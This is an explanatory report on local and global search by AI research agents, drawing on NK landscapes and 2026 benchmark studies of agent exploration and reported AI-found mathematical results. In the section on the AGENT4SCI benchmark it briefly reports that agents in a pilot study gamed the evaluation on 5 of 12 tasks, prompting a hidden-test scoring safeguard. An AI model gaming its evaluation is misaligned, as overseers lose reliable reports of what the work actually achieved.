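# Local and Global Search by AI Systems in Rugged Optimisation Landscapes

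## Landscapes, local optima and the two kinds of search

Local search and global search are two ways of looking for a good solution when there are too many possibilities to try them all. Local search starts from one solution and moves to similar ones. Global search looks for the best solutions anywhere, even if they barely resemble the starting point. The distinction comes from optimisation, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how to find the best of many options. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because language models work as research agents. A model proposes a change to an algorithm or a molecule, for example, then runs an experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. Researchers disagree about whether such agents reliably find good solutions far from where they began or mainly improve the ones nearby.

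The *search space* of a problem is the set of all solutions that someone could try, and it is usually enormous. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, use the example of a travelling salesman who must visit N cities by the shortest route. Ten cities allow 3,628,800 orders of visit, and twenty allow about 2.4 × 10^18. Each route has a *score*, which is higher for shorter routes. Moving through the space also requires a rule for which solutions are *neighbours*, one step apart. Kauffman and Levin count two routes as neighbours if swapping two cities turns one into the other, which gives each ten-city route 45 neighbours. Which solutions are neighbours therefore depends on the choice of move as well as on the problem. Exchanging four cities at once, for example, would give every route a different set of neighbours without changing the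 set of routes.

A *landscape* is a search space with its scores and its neighbour rule. A *local optimum* is a solution that scores higher than all its neighbours, and the *global optimum* is the best solution in the whole space. The simplest local search is *hill climbing*, which keeps a change only if it improves the score and therefore stops at the first local optimum it reaches. A local optimum's *basin* is the set of starting points from which hill climbing ends at that optimum. A landscape is *rugged* if it has many local optima and a solution's score is a poor guide to its neighbours' scores.

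### Where the picture comes from

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape in a 1932 paper, which Pigliucci (2008) revisits in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*. Wright treated each possible combination of genes as a point, placed it next to the combinations that differ from it by one gene, and used fitness as the height. He argued that natural selection easily carries a species to the nearest peak, but that "there may be innumerable other peaks which are higher" on the far side of valleys. Wright saw getting from a lower peak to a higher one as the central problem of evolution, and proposed that a species splits into small local populations, some of which drift off their peak by chance until selection carries them up another. Biologists still dispute how often this happens.

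Drawing a landscape as a flat contour map can mislead in AI as much as in biology. Wright drew his that way, while admitting that a faithful version would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci objects that gene combinations cannot be arranged on a plane so that each touches only those that differ from it by one gene, and that the peaks and valleys in the drawing therefore have no clear meaning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a solution has thousands of neighbours, and what looks like a summit on the map may have an upward step in a direction the map leaves out. The definitions above still hold, because they only compare a solution with its neighbours.

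### A landscape with eight solutions

Two strings of three bits are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit, so each of the eight strings has three neighbours. The scores in this table are invented.

| String | Score | Best neighbour | Hill climbing ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.45 | 001 (0.60) | 001 |
| 001 | 0.60 | 011 (0.55) | 001 |
| 010 | 0.50 | 110 (0.58) | 111 |
| 011 | 0.55 | 111 (0.90) | 111 |
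| 100 | 0.40 | 110 (0.58) | 111 |
| 101 | 0.52 | 111 (0.90) | 111 |
| 110 | 0.58 | 111 (0.90) | 111 |
| 111 | 0.90 | 110 (0.58) | 111 |

Suppose the climb starts at 000 and always takes the best neighbour. The neighbours of 000 are 100 (0.40), 010 (0.50) and 001 (0.60), so it moves to 001. Changing any one digit of 001 lowers the score, to 0.45 for 000, 0.52 for 101 or 0.55 for 011. The climb therefore stops at 001, with two thirds of the best string's score.

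Six of the eight starts lead to 111 and two lead to 001. A climb from a random start therefore finds the global optimum three times in four, which is why restarting from fresh points is a standard remedy. Another is annealing, which accepts some steps downhill. Hill climbing cannot leave 001. To reach 111 it would have to change two bits, one at a time, and both intermediate strings, 011 and 101, are worse than 001.

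A rule that also allowed two-bit changes would make 111 a neighbour of 001, and 001 would stop being a local optimum even though no score had changed. But the search would have more neighbours to check. A string of 100 bits has 100 neighbours under the one-bit rule, 5,050 if up to two bits may change and 166,750 if up to three may.

The rule for choosing among improvements also affects where a climb ends. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, distinguish "greedy" walks, which take the best neighbour, from walks that take any better neighbour at random. (Writing on AI agents now uses "greedy" for hill climbing in general.) Under the random rule, half of the climbs from 000 go straight to 001. The other half go to 010, from which they can still reach either optimum. Three in eight of all climbs from 000 end at 111, so two runs from the same start can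 finish at different heights purely by chance.

### The NK model

Eight strings are too few to show what happens as problems grow. The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed with Levin and Weinberger, generates landscapes of any size and lets the researcher set how rugged they are. A solution has N parts, each in one of two states. The contribution of each part to the score depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. With K others involved there are 2^(K+1) combinations of states, and the model assigns each combination a random number between 0 and 1. The score is the average of the N contributions:

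F = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

Kauffman and Weinberger work through a case with N = 3 and K = 2. In their table, the three parts of 000 contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.47. Flipping the last bit changes all three contributions, to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which raises the score to 0.50. Their landscape, like the one above, has two local optima.

If K = 0, the parts do not interact. Each part has a better state whatever the others are doing, so there is a single peak, and hill climbing reaches it from anywhere in N/2 steps on average. At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every part affects every other, and changing one bit gives the whole string a fresh random score. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, give the short argument for how many local optima to expect. A string and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent scores, and each is equally likely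 to be the highest. The string is therefore a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1), and since there are 2^N strings, the expected number of local optima is

2^N / (N + 1)

For N = 3 this is 8/4 = 2. For N = 20 it is 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000.

Most problems presumably lie between the extremes, where Kauffman and Weinberger relied on simulation. With N = 16, they found on average 26 local optima at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. With N = 96, climbs shorten from about 49 steps when the parts are independent to about five when they all interact. The average score at which climbs stop also falls, from 0.71 at K = 2 to 0.58 at maximum K, where a random string would score about 0.5. The score of the best string in the space does not appear to fall in the same way. On a very rugged landscape, hill climbing therefore stops early and misses most of the possible improvement.

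A landscape with many local optima is not always hard to search. Kauffman and Weinberger report that when K is small, the highest optima lie close together and have the largest basins, so hill climbing tends to reach a good one. One landscape that Durrett and Limic simulated, with N = 256 and K = 1, has almost 70 trillion local optima. None of them differs from the global optimum in more than 120 bits, and a typical one differs in 40 to 75, whereas two random strings differ in about 128. The arrangement of the optima matters as much as their number, and in a real problem it can be determined only by measurement.

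A search can escape a local optimum by jumping to a distant solution. Kauffman and Levin analyse jumps so long that the score at the start gives no information about the score at the landing point. Such a jump can cross any valley, but it amounts to drawing a new solution at random, so improvements become rarer as the current solution gets better. Long jumps are worthwhile only if there is some independent reason to expect a good landing. Language models might have one, since they know a great deal about how people have solved similar problems.

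### Propose, evaluate, revise

The AI systems in this report share a loop that *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes as propose, evaluate and revise. A language model receives a description of the task and writes a solution. An evaluator, such as a program that compiles and times the code, returns a score or an error message. The surrounding software adds the attempt and its result to the model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

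Redko and colleagues compare search by a language model with classical black-box optimisation, in which the only information available is the scores of the points tried. Bayesian optimisation, a standard example, fits a statistical model of the landscape, including the uncertainty in each region, and updates it after every trial. In their notation the next proposal is q(θₖ), where θₖ is the state of the optimiser after k trials. For a language model it is q(θ, cₖ), where θ is the weights, the numbers fixed in advance by training, and cₖ is the context, the record of earlier attempts and results. Only the context changes during the run. A language model can therefore make a good guess before it has any feedback, which a classical method starting from nothing cannot, but its way of interpreting feedback stays the same however much arrives. The formula doesn't rule out distant proposals, so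 experiments are needed to show how local the search actually is.

Designs differ in what they keep between rounds. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) describes a framework that keeps a single current best solution and uses a classical rule to decide whether a new proposal replaces it. FunSearch, an earlier system that evolves programs with a language model, keeps a whole population. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with more freedom. They edit files, run their own tests and submit work for a score as often as they choose, and one run can go through hundreds of solutions over several days.

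In all these designs, a model can change one constant in a program or rewrite the whole program in one step, so strictly speaking every solution is a neighbour of every other. When researchers call an agent's search local, they mean that it tends to make small moves, even though it can make large ones.

### Candidates and principles

Whether a move counts as small depends on the level at which it is described. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels. A *candidate* is a concrete solution that the system proposes and the evaluator scores. A *principle* is the design idea that a family of candidates shares.

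Their example is a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernel computes attention, the step in which a language model compares the word it is working on with stored data, called keys and values, about earlier words. One principle is to pad the keys and values to a common size and process them in a single large matrix multiplication. Another is to split them into blocks, work on the blocks in parallel and merge the partial results. A programmer can follow either principle and write dozens of kernels that differ only in tile size, the amount of data the processor handles at a time. Each of these kernels is a new candidate, but it uses the same principle as the others.

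Ran and colleagues write the loop as a choice in two stages. Given the history H, the system settles on a principle p with probability P(p | H) and then on a candidate x that follows it:

q(x | H) = Σₚ q(x | p, H) · P(p | H)

The formula shows how a search can be stuck while still producing new candidates. If P(p | H) has concentrated on one principle, the candidates can all differ but share the same design idea.

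"Distant" accordingly has two meanings. Distance between candidates means that the solutions themselves differ a lot. It can be measured by how many bits differ or, for source code, by how few short runs of code two files have in common, which is the measure Ran and colleagues use for kernels. Distance between principles means that the solutions work in different ways. Two solutions can be distant in one sense but not the other. Renaming every variable in a program changes much of its text but not its method, while a modest edit can replace the method.

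Distance between principles is also much harder to measure. Ran and colleagues need a separate measure for each kind of problem, such as the core structure, or scaffold, that a family of molecules shares. Cai and colleagues have a language model describe what each solution does, so that similarities in the code matter less. The model then judges which of two solutions takes an approach more like that of a third. They draw a map from many such judgments and call the regions where single runs stay "idea basins". The map agrees with 85% of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the judgments are consistent with one another, but not that a human expert would draw the same map.

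There are also valleys between principles. The first kernel built on a new principle may well be slower than the tenth refinement of a kernel built on the old one, even if the new principle would produce a faster kernel after equal work. An agent that keeps only immediate improvements will then abandon the new principle, just as hill climbing at 001 rejects 011.

### Three views

Researchers hold three views on local and global search by AI agents. The first is that agents mainly improve solutions close to those they already have, and that long runs stall because the agents keep refining the same few principles. The second, opposing view is that AI systems do find good solutions far from any starting point, so the stalls reflect particular models and set-ups rather than a general limit. The third is that repeated local improvement is enough, because many small steps that build on each other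 can add up to a solution as good as any a wider search would have found.

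## The view that AI agents mainly improve nearby solutions

Supporters of this view can point to a mechanism as well as to experiments. It starts from the contrast between a classical optimiser, whose state θₖ changes after every trial, and a language model, whose weights θ stay fixed while its context cₖ grows. Redko and colleagues write down how each of them takes in a new result. For the classical optimiser the rule is

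θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Here xₖ₊₁ is the latest candidate, yₖ₊₁ is the signal that comes back from testing it, such as a score or an error message, and U is the update rule, which belongs to the algorithm. For an agent built on a language model the rule is

cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

where π is the surrounding software that adds the candidate and its result to the context.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) shows how an update rule can guide a search. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution and keeps track of the distribution's centre, size and shape. As results come in, it moves the centre towards the better candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions where it has found improvements. It can search widely at first and narrow the search as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

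The second rule does not force a language model to search locally, since the model could use the record of earlier results to pick an untried region. But feedback cannot change how the model uses that record. A model that learned in training to refine the best result so far will keep doing so even after this stops working.

### Fifty trials on unknown functions

Redko and colleagues tested the idea on problems where a model's general knowledge is of little use. The model received the permitted range of each variable and a list of its earlier proposals with their losses, but was not told which function it was optimising. Three models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each had 50 trials per problem, as did CMA-ES.

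There were four sets of problems. The first contained 100 functions of two variables, assembled at random from powers, sines and cosines. The second contained 100 problems about physical systems such as springs, pendulums and electrical circuits, in which the task was to recover two hidden constants from the system's behaviour over time. The other two sets came from BBOB, a standard benchmark for black-box optimisation, and had 48 problems each, with two variables in one set and five in the other. These are the averages over the three models:

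| Problem set | Wins, model v. CMA-ES | Space covered, model | Space covered, CMA-ES | Straightness, model | Straightness, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 82–18 | 35% | 45% | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Physical systems | 40–60 | 22% | 71% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| BBOB, two variables | 26–22 | 26% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| BBOB, five variables | 13–35 | 20% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Redko and colleagues measure coverage by taking the smallest ball that is centred on the average of the trial points and contains them all, then dividing its volume by that of the whole space. Straightness is the distance between the first and last trial divided by the total length of the path. A straight line scores 1, and a random walk of 50 steps scores about 0.14. By these measures, the models tended to keep moving in one direction, while CMA-ES moved back and forth over a larger area.

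The models won easily on the random functions and lost on the physical problems, as one would expect of hill climbing. A model that was simply bad at numerical optimisation would lose on all four sets. The random functions have many minima that are good enough, partly because the loss is the absolute value of a function F. If F is positive in one part of the square and negative in another, the loss is zero along a whole curve between them. A search that goes downhill from almost anywhere has a good chance of reaching such a curve. On the physical problems the best solution is isolated, so going downhill from the wrong place doesn't lead to it.

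Two further results support this reading. On the five-variable problems, Redko and colleagues extended the budget to 100 trials for two of the models, and both fell further behind. DeepSeek-V3.2's record against CMA-ES dropped from 12–36 to 5–43. The researchers also gave each model ten random points with their losses and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when the prompt told the model to behave like Bayesian optimisation. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test function was a smooth bowl with a single minimum, where staying near the best point is sensible.

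DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result on the random functions does not fit this view. It covered 71% of the space, more than CMA-ES, and won 89–11. On the physical problems it covered only 14%. A model with fixed weights can evidently search widely, at least sometimes.

Exploring more of the space does not guarantee better results. Redko and colleagues also placed the models inside a tree search, which branches out from earlier points and makes a point of visiting neglected ones. It covered between 79% and 96% of the space on average, but the plain models beat it on all four problem sets, though only narrowly on the five-variable one. The tree search spent most of its trials exploring and few improving the solutions it found, which Redko and colleagues attribute partly to their choice of settings. Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES keeps the search state and the language model can override CMA-ES's proposals,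 beat the plain models 67–33 on the physical problems and 38–10 on the five-variable ones.

These experiments are clean because they leave out most of what a research agent normally has. A point in the plane has no design idea behind it, so the model cannot switch between design principles, and the only distance between solutions is numerical. The model also cannot use what it knows about how people have solved similar problems. Even in the physical set, the prompt mentioned a physical system without saying which one. More information seems to help. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, described the mathematical structure of each problem to the model and found that it could often produce near-optimal solutions. Reliability still fell as the number of variables grew, although rounds of corrective feedback let the model handle larger problems.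 Runs of 50 or 100 trials are also weak evidence about a run of several days, in which an agent has time to notice that it is stuck.

### Staying close to what is familiar

Redko and colleagues gave models a more practical task, writing kernels for graphics processors. Five rounds of feedback generally raised the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results in CUDA, the usual language for this, but the share fell in TVM IR, a much rarer representation. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 65% to 35% on one group of TVM IR kernels with small inputs.

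At the benchmark's standard input sizes, the models were roughly level with MetaSchedule, a classical search program for TVM, but at small, atypical sizes MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases. The models tended to reuse the same few settings whatever input size the prompt specified, and in one task three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. When other settings would have suited the input better, this made kernels up to 1.76 times slower.

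This suggests that "nearby" can also mean close to the solutions that a language model's training has made likely. The model starts from those solutions and may stay close to them even when its successive proposals look quite different from one another. Redko and colleagues caution that unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, since the CUDA and TVM tasks also began from different kinds of code.

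### Gains on twenty scientific benchmarks

Stronger agents working on real problems offer a better test. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGENT4SCI, a collection of 20 published benchmarks on which scientists train machine-learning models. The subjects include carbon storage in forests, the design of RNA molecules and the search for dark matter. Each run starts from the best published model, which the researchers first reproduced. The agent has eight H200 graphics processors and 12 hours to improve it without human help. A separate agent scores the result on hidden test data. Zhong and colleagues added this safeguard after agents in a pilot study gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks.

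On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the best published result. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 4.4%. A few large gains account for much of these averages. Two benchmarks contributed more than half of Opus's total improvement, and its median improvement was 5.6%.

The agents achieved most of this with routine engineering. They tuned learning rates, made networks deeper or wider, and replaced parts of a model with other standard parts. On a Mars-Bench task that involves finding cone-shaped landforms in images of Mars, for instance, Opus swapped one well-known object detector for another and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4. The agents rarely made changes that drew on the science of the problem.

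The agents did more than adjust numbers. When Zhong and colleagues repeated six benchmarks with Opus restricted to tuning numerical settings, its gain fell from 46.4% to 4.3% on Mars-Bench and from 11.9% to 1.4% on a benchmark of chemical mixtures, so most of the improvement on those two came from structural changes. Replacing a detector can even count as a change of principle, but any specialist would have known the new principle, and the agents mostly kept to standard methods.

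How the runs unfolded supports the local-search view more directly. Agents produced varied ideas early and then narrowed their search, which Zhong and colleagues call exploration collapse. An agent might discover in the first hour that a particular activation function (a small formula applied throughout a neural network) improves the score. It would then often spend the remaining eleven hours adjusting learning rates and random seeds around that choice. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* describes a similar narrowing, in which the principles stop changing while new candidates keep appearing.

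An agent's result can depend heavily on a choice it makes early in a run. Zhong and colleagues ran Opus four times from the same starting point on PFDelta, a benchmark on predicting how electricity flows through a power grid. Opus cut the error by 64% and 65% in the two runs where it found a less obvious way to define the training objective, and by 33% and 29% in the other two. Results varied much less on the five other benchmarks they repeated, where the gains came from ordinary engineering. An agent that depends on chance for its best idea can find a distant solution, but not reliably.

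### Asking for new methods

AGENT4SCI rewards any improvement, so an agent has little reason to try an unproven idea when tuning is working. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly for new methods in *MLS-Bench*, which has 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change a single component, such as the optimiser or the training objective, and it receives the full code of at least three strong human methods. Its method must work in several settings, such as different datasets. A limit on model size prevents the agent from winning just by making the model bigger.

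On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Because different methods win on different measures, the best human method for each task averages 42.6 overall. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 with the first proposal it tested and 36.0 with its final one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9, and the other three models scored between 23 and 28. An agent that resubmitted the best human method would have matched its score, so these lower scores reflect attempts at original methods that fell short. But Opus beat the human score in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7, and in optimisation and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3.

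Agents could run only three tests per task, which is too few to establish a plateau. Lyu and colleagues therefore let Gemini 3.1 Pro search much more extensively on a smaller group of tasks. They sampled many independent first proposals, allowed more rounds of experiments, and ran an evolutionary search over a population of programs. Scores on the simpler tasks often rose, then soon levelled off. On a difficult deep-learning task, none of the extra search matched the best human method. The evolutionary search also overfitted. Its results held steady or improved in the settings visible to the model but got worse in a hidden setting.

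Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the combination as new. New components were rare, and usually came without an explanation of why they should work. Recombination is not necessarily local, since joining two existing ideas can produce something far from either. But Lyu and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human code, and found that for the three weakest models, an agent's score depended significantly on the quality of the human methods its code resembled. This looks much more like staying close to a known solution than recombination does.

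The same tendency seems weaker in better models. When Lyu and colleagues told the models to engineer a better result instead of inventing a method, the weaker models improved, while Opus and Gemini performed about the same. All five models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* that Moonshot and Alibaba had included a 30-task version of MLS-Bench in the launch results of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. It expected scores to keep rising with stronger models, but the top scores were still low.

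Some of the difficulty may come from how agents judge experiments rather than how far they search. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues let agents decide how to divide a computing budget between small trial runs and larger ones, as researchers who train language models must. Four of the five models did worse when they made this decision than under the fixed schedule. An agent that misjudges which experiments are informative can find a good distant idea and then discard it, which from the outside looks the same as never having searched there.

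### Plateaus and stepping stones

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, has stated the view in its most general form. *Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026), a summary of one of her talks, reports that the best agents improve quickly at first when they work on the same open problems as human experts. With more time and computing power, the humans keep improving but the agents stall. The summary gives no figures for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments above.

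Raileanu argues that many important inventions depended on earlier ones made for some other purpose. Nobody could have reached the personal computer by improving the abacus. It required the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals. A search that keeps only what raises the current score would have discarded the vacuum tube, because the tube was no use for calculation at the time. She concludes that hill climbing towards a fixed goal tends to miss the stepping stones to a much better solution, and she favours rewarding novelty as well as performance.

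This diagnosis differs from that of Redko and colleagues. If the problem is the fixed weights, an agent that updated itself properly during a run should escape it, but even a perfect updating rule would not help if the problem is the score, which does not reward stepping stones. Human researchers face the same gap in the score, but they can keep an idea because it seems interesting. Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model judge what a person would find interesting. She also suggests that the plateau might move, because language models train on material from far more fields than any scientist can master and could find connections between them.

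### A shallow habit or a deep limit

Zhong and colleagues tried to correct the narrowing with three short instruction documents, which they call skills. One has the agent review the literature before it works on any code, rank its ideas by ambition and try the boldest first. It also has the agent act as a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on tuning. Another covers practical matters, such as keeping all the processors busy and diagnosing failed experiments. The third interrupts the agent once an hour with questions, including whether it is designing creative experiments or just adjusting settings.

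With the skills, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The skill documents contain no advice about particular benchmarks, and the models' weights did not change. In the notation of Redko and colleagues, only the context and the software around the model changed. This is strong evidence that part of the problem is a habit, because a few pages of general advice should not nearly double an agent's gains if its fixed weights strictly limited how widely it searches.

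Some of the new solutions also worked in a different way. On CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting forest carbon over several decades, Opus without the skills combined 14 models of the existing type, which forecast one step at a time. With the skills, it switched to an architecture that produces the whole forecast at once. The improvement grew from 14.7% to 35.3%, and the new models ran about 500 times faster than the original.

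The doubled average still overstates how much wider the search became. Zhong and colleagues added all three skills together, so some of the gain may come from using the hardware better. They also wrote the skills after studying failures on these same benchmarks, and warn that the benefit may not fully carry over to others. Opus's median improvement rose only from 5.6% to about 8.5%, and Codex did worse with the skills on 8 of the 20 benchmarks. The largest single result was a 91% reduction in error on PFDelta, where Opus used its neural network's prediction as a starting point and then refined it with the equations of the power grid. This showed real insight into the problem, but the grids were small enough for a conventional solver to give an exact answer, and the benchmark did not penalise slow methods.

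In longer runs, Zhong and colleagues gave Opus and Codex, both with the skills, three days on each of two problems. One was a harder version of PFDelta with a much larger grid and a penalty for slow answers. Opus tried a range of architectures in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates, and cut the error by 88%. Codex spent about a day on ordinary changes before combining its network with a fast solver that does more computation on the difficult cases, which cut the error by 99.5%. On CarbonGlobe, the other problem, neither agent found the architecture that Opus had found in a 12-hour run. Codex went nearly 40 hours without progress and then blended dozens of models. This improved its results on the validation data by 37%, but on the hidden test data the model it submitted did 25% worse than the one it had started from.

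So the skills made a change of direction more likely but not dependable, and the hourly reminders did not stop Opus from spending two and a half days on learning rates. Simply telling an agent about better ideas can achieve even less. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026), agents built a search system for telecom fault reports. The best agent-built system put a correct document first 34% of the time, compared with 38% for the best human system. No agent tried the three main techniques behind the human result, even when the instructions named them.

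None of this shows that language models cannot move beyond the obvious solution. Some researchers have argued that the models' structure prevents them from jumping from evidence to new basic assumptions. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one step of such a jump with small formal puzzles in which the standard way to complete a pattern is wrong and essentially one other answer fits. Three models solved 159 of 162 trials on one family of puzzles. This result counts against a structural limit at this step, but the puzzle's constraints rule out the obvious answer, whereas a research agent has to work out for itself that its current approach has little room left for improvement, usually while small changes are still raising the score.

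## The view that AI systems do find distant solutions

Redko and colleagues tested language models on functions the models had no prior information about. In most research, a model has a great deal of information about the problem, and the case for global search depends on that information. A language model can use a principle from another field to build a candidate solution in a single step, without having to alter an existing solution at random and wait for the score.

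Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a distant solution. Suppose a string of 100 bits is a local optimum, and the nearest better string differs from it in five bits. There are 75,287,520 ways to pick five bits out of 100, so a method that flips five at random needs about 75 million attempts on average. If a model has read about a similar problem in which those five parts change together, and proposes this change 1% of the time, it needs about 100. In the notation of Ran and colleagues, the model's knowledge gives a distant principle p a reasonable probability P(p | H) before the history H contains any results. Kauffman and Levin analysed long jumps made without such knowledge.

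The winning principle can be new to the model, because the model can also combine techniques from different fields. A set of 10,000 techniques contains about 50 million pairs, and a specialist in one field, who knows only some of the techniques, can form fewer pairs.

Knowledge can also limit a search, as when models kept reusing familiar kernel settings. The argument makes distant jumps plausible, but only results can show how often they succeed.

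### From move 37 to AlphaEvolve

The usual historical example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The move looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, but AlphaGo won the game. However, AlphaGo was not a language model. It had learned from human games and from playing against itself, and it looked ahead through a tree of possible continuations.

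In 2023, FunSearch used a language model to evolve short programs that build cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method to much longer programs. A researcher supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. The system then repeatedly proposes, evaluates and revises programs. A Gemini model proposes each edit, using several earlier programs from a database as context. The database keeps some unusual programs as well as the best ones, so a new approach can survive for a while even if it scores lower than the best programs.

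One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice, first to blocks and then within them, reduces the 4×4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a better method that also worked on the blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It differs in kind from Strassen's solution because it treats the 4×4 matrix as a whole instead of applying a 2×2 method twice.

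The language model improved a numerical program that searches for such schemes, and the improved program, rather than the model itself, found the one with 48 multiplications. The model made a chain of 15 edits, which changed how the program started its search and how it penalised errors, among other things. A series of fairly ordinary changes to a search program therefore led to a distant solution, on a problem that people had already put into a suitable form.

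### An algorithm that timing could not have found

In autumn 2026 the most striking results were complete mathematical arguments. One of them concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and in October 2026 models at Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a smaller factor, as

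2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Both companies' algorithms count all the solutions, although the problem only requires detecting whether there is one.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, though somebody presumably chose the problem. The run produced 14 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's 92 references include three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, alongside research on satisfiability and tensors. This fits the argument from broad knowledge, although references cannot show where an idea came from.

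The algorithm is useless in practice, which makes it more interesting as a case of search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. A loop like AlphaEvolve's, which runs each candidate and measures it, would have found no difference between this algorithm and brute force, so the landscape would have been flat. The model can only have found the algorithm by reasoning about inputs too large for anyone to test.

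Specialists soon found simpler versions. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. This suggests that the idea did not require techniques beyond their reach. It still counts as distant from where people were looking, because for 27 years researchers had treated the hypothesis as a foundation for other results.

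### Unique Games and the October release

As of 6 October, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. The best-known result in computer science is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area often use an error-correcting code, which turns a short answer into a long, redundant string. A noise test then checks the string by comparing its values at slightly different positions. The central step in the model's proof was to construct a new code with such a test.

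The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, judged the code completely new. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) prints her first reactions, in which she called the construction "some alien craziness" and noted that it was recursive and resembled neither of the two codes specialists would expect. She still thinks a proof may exist with a third code, which she finds more natural. Her judgement is strong evidence of a distant principle, because she knew the nearby ones well and had a favourite among them.

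The release also contained a proof that L = BPL, which means a computer with very little memory gains no extra power from random numbers. Hardly anyone had doubted this, and a subcommunity had been trying to prove it. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people still understood almost none of the proofs, so it was too early to judge how original this one was.

Other results are easier to classify as distant. The model found a way to multiply n×n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous exponent was about 2.37, and Aaronson describes the approach as completely different. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme gives an exponent of about 2.79 when applied repeatedly to blocks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a similar change of approach on the old question of whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions.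 It has been known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result was to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain type of formula, which nobody could do. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

Leech and colleagues also discuss a result that looks more like recombination. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The model proved that they all lie within a fixed distance of that line. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance smaller than the known limit. The proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but its main contribution is to make two existing methods work together. One reader found "nothing much" original in it. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody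 had imagined proving such a result without proving the whole hypothesis, which suggests that familiar methods led to a result experts were not looking for.

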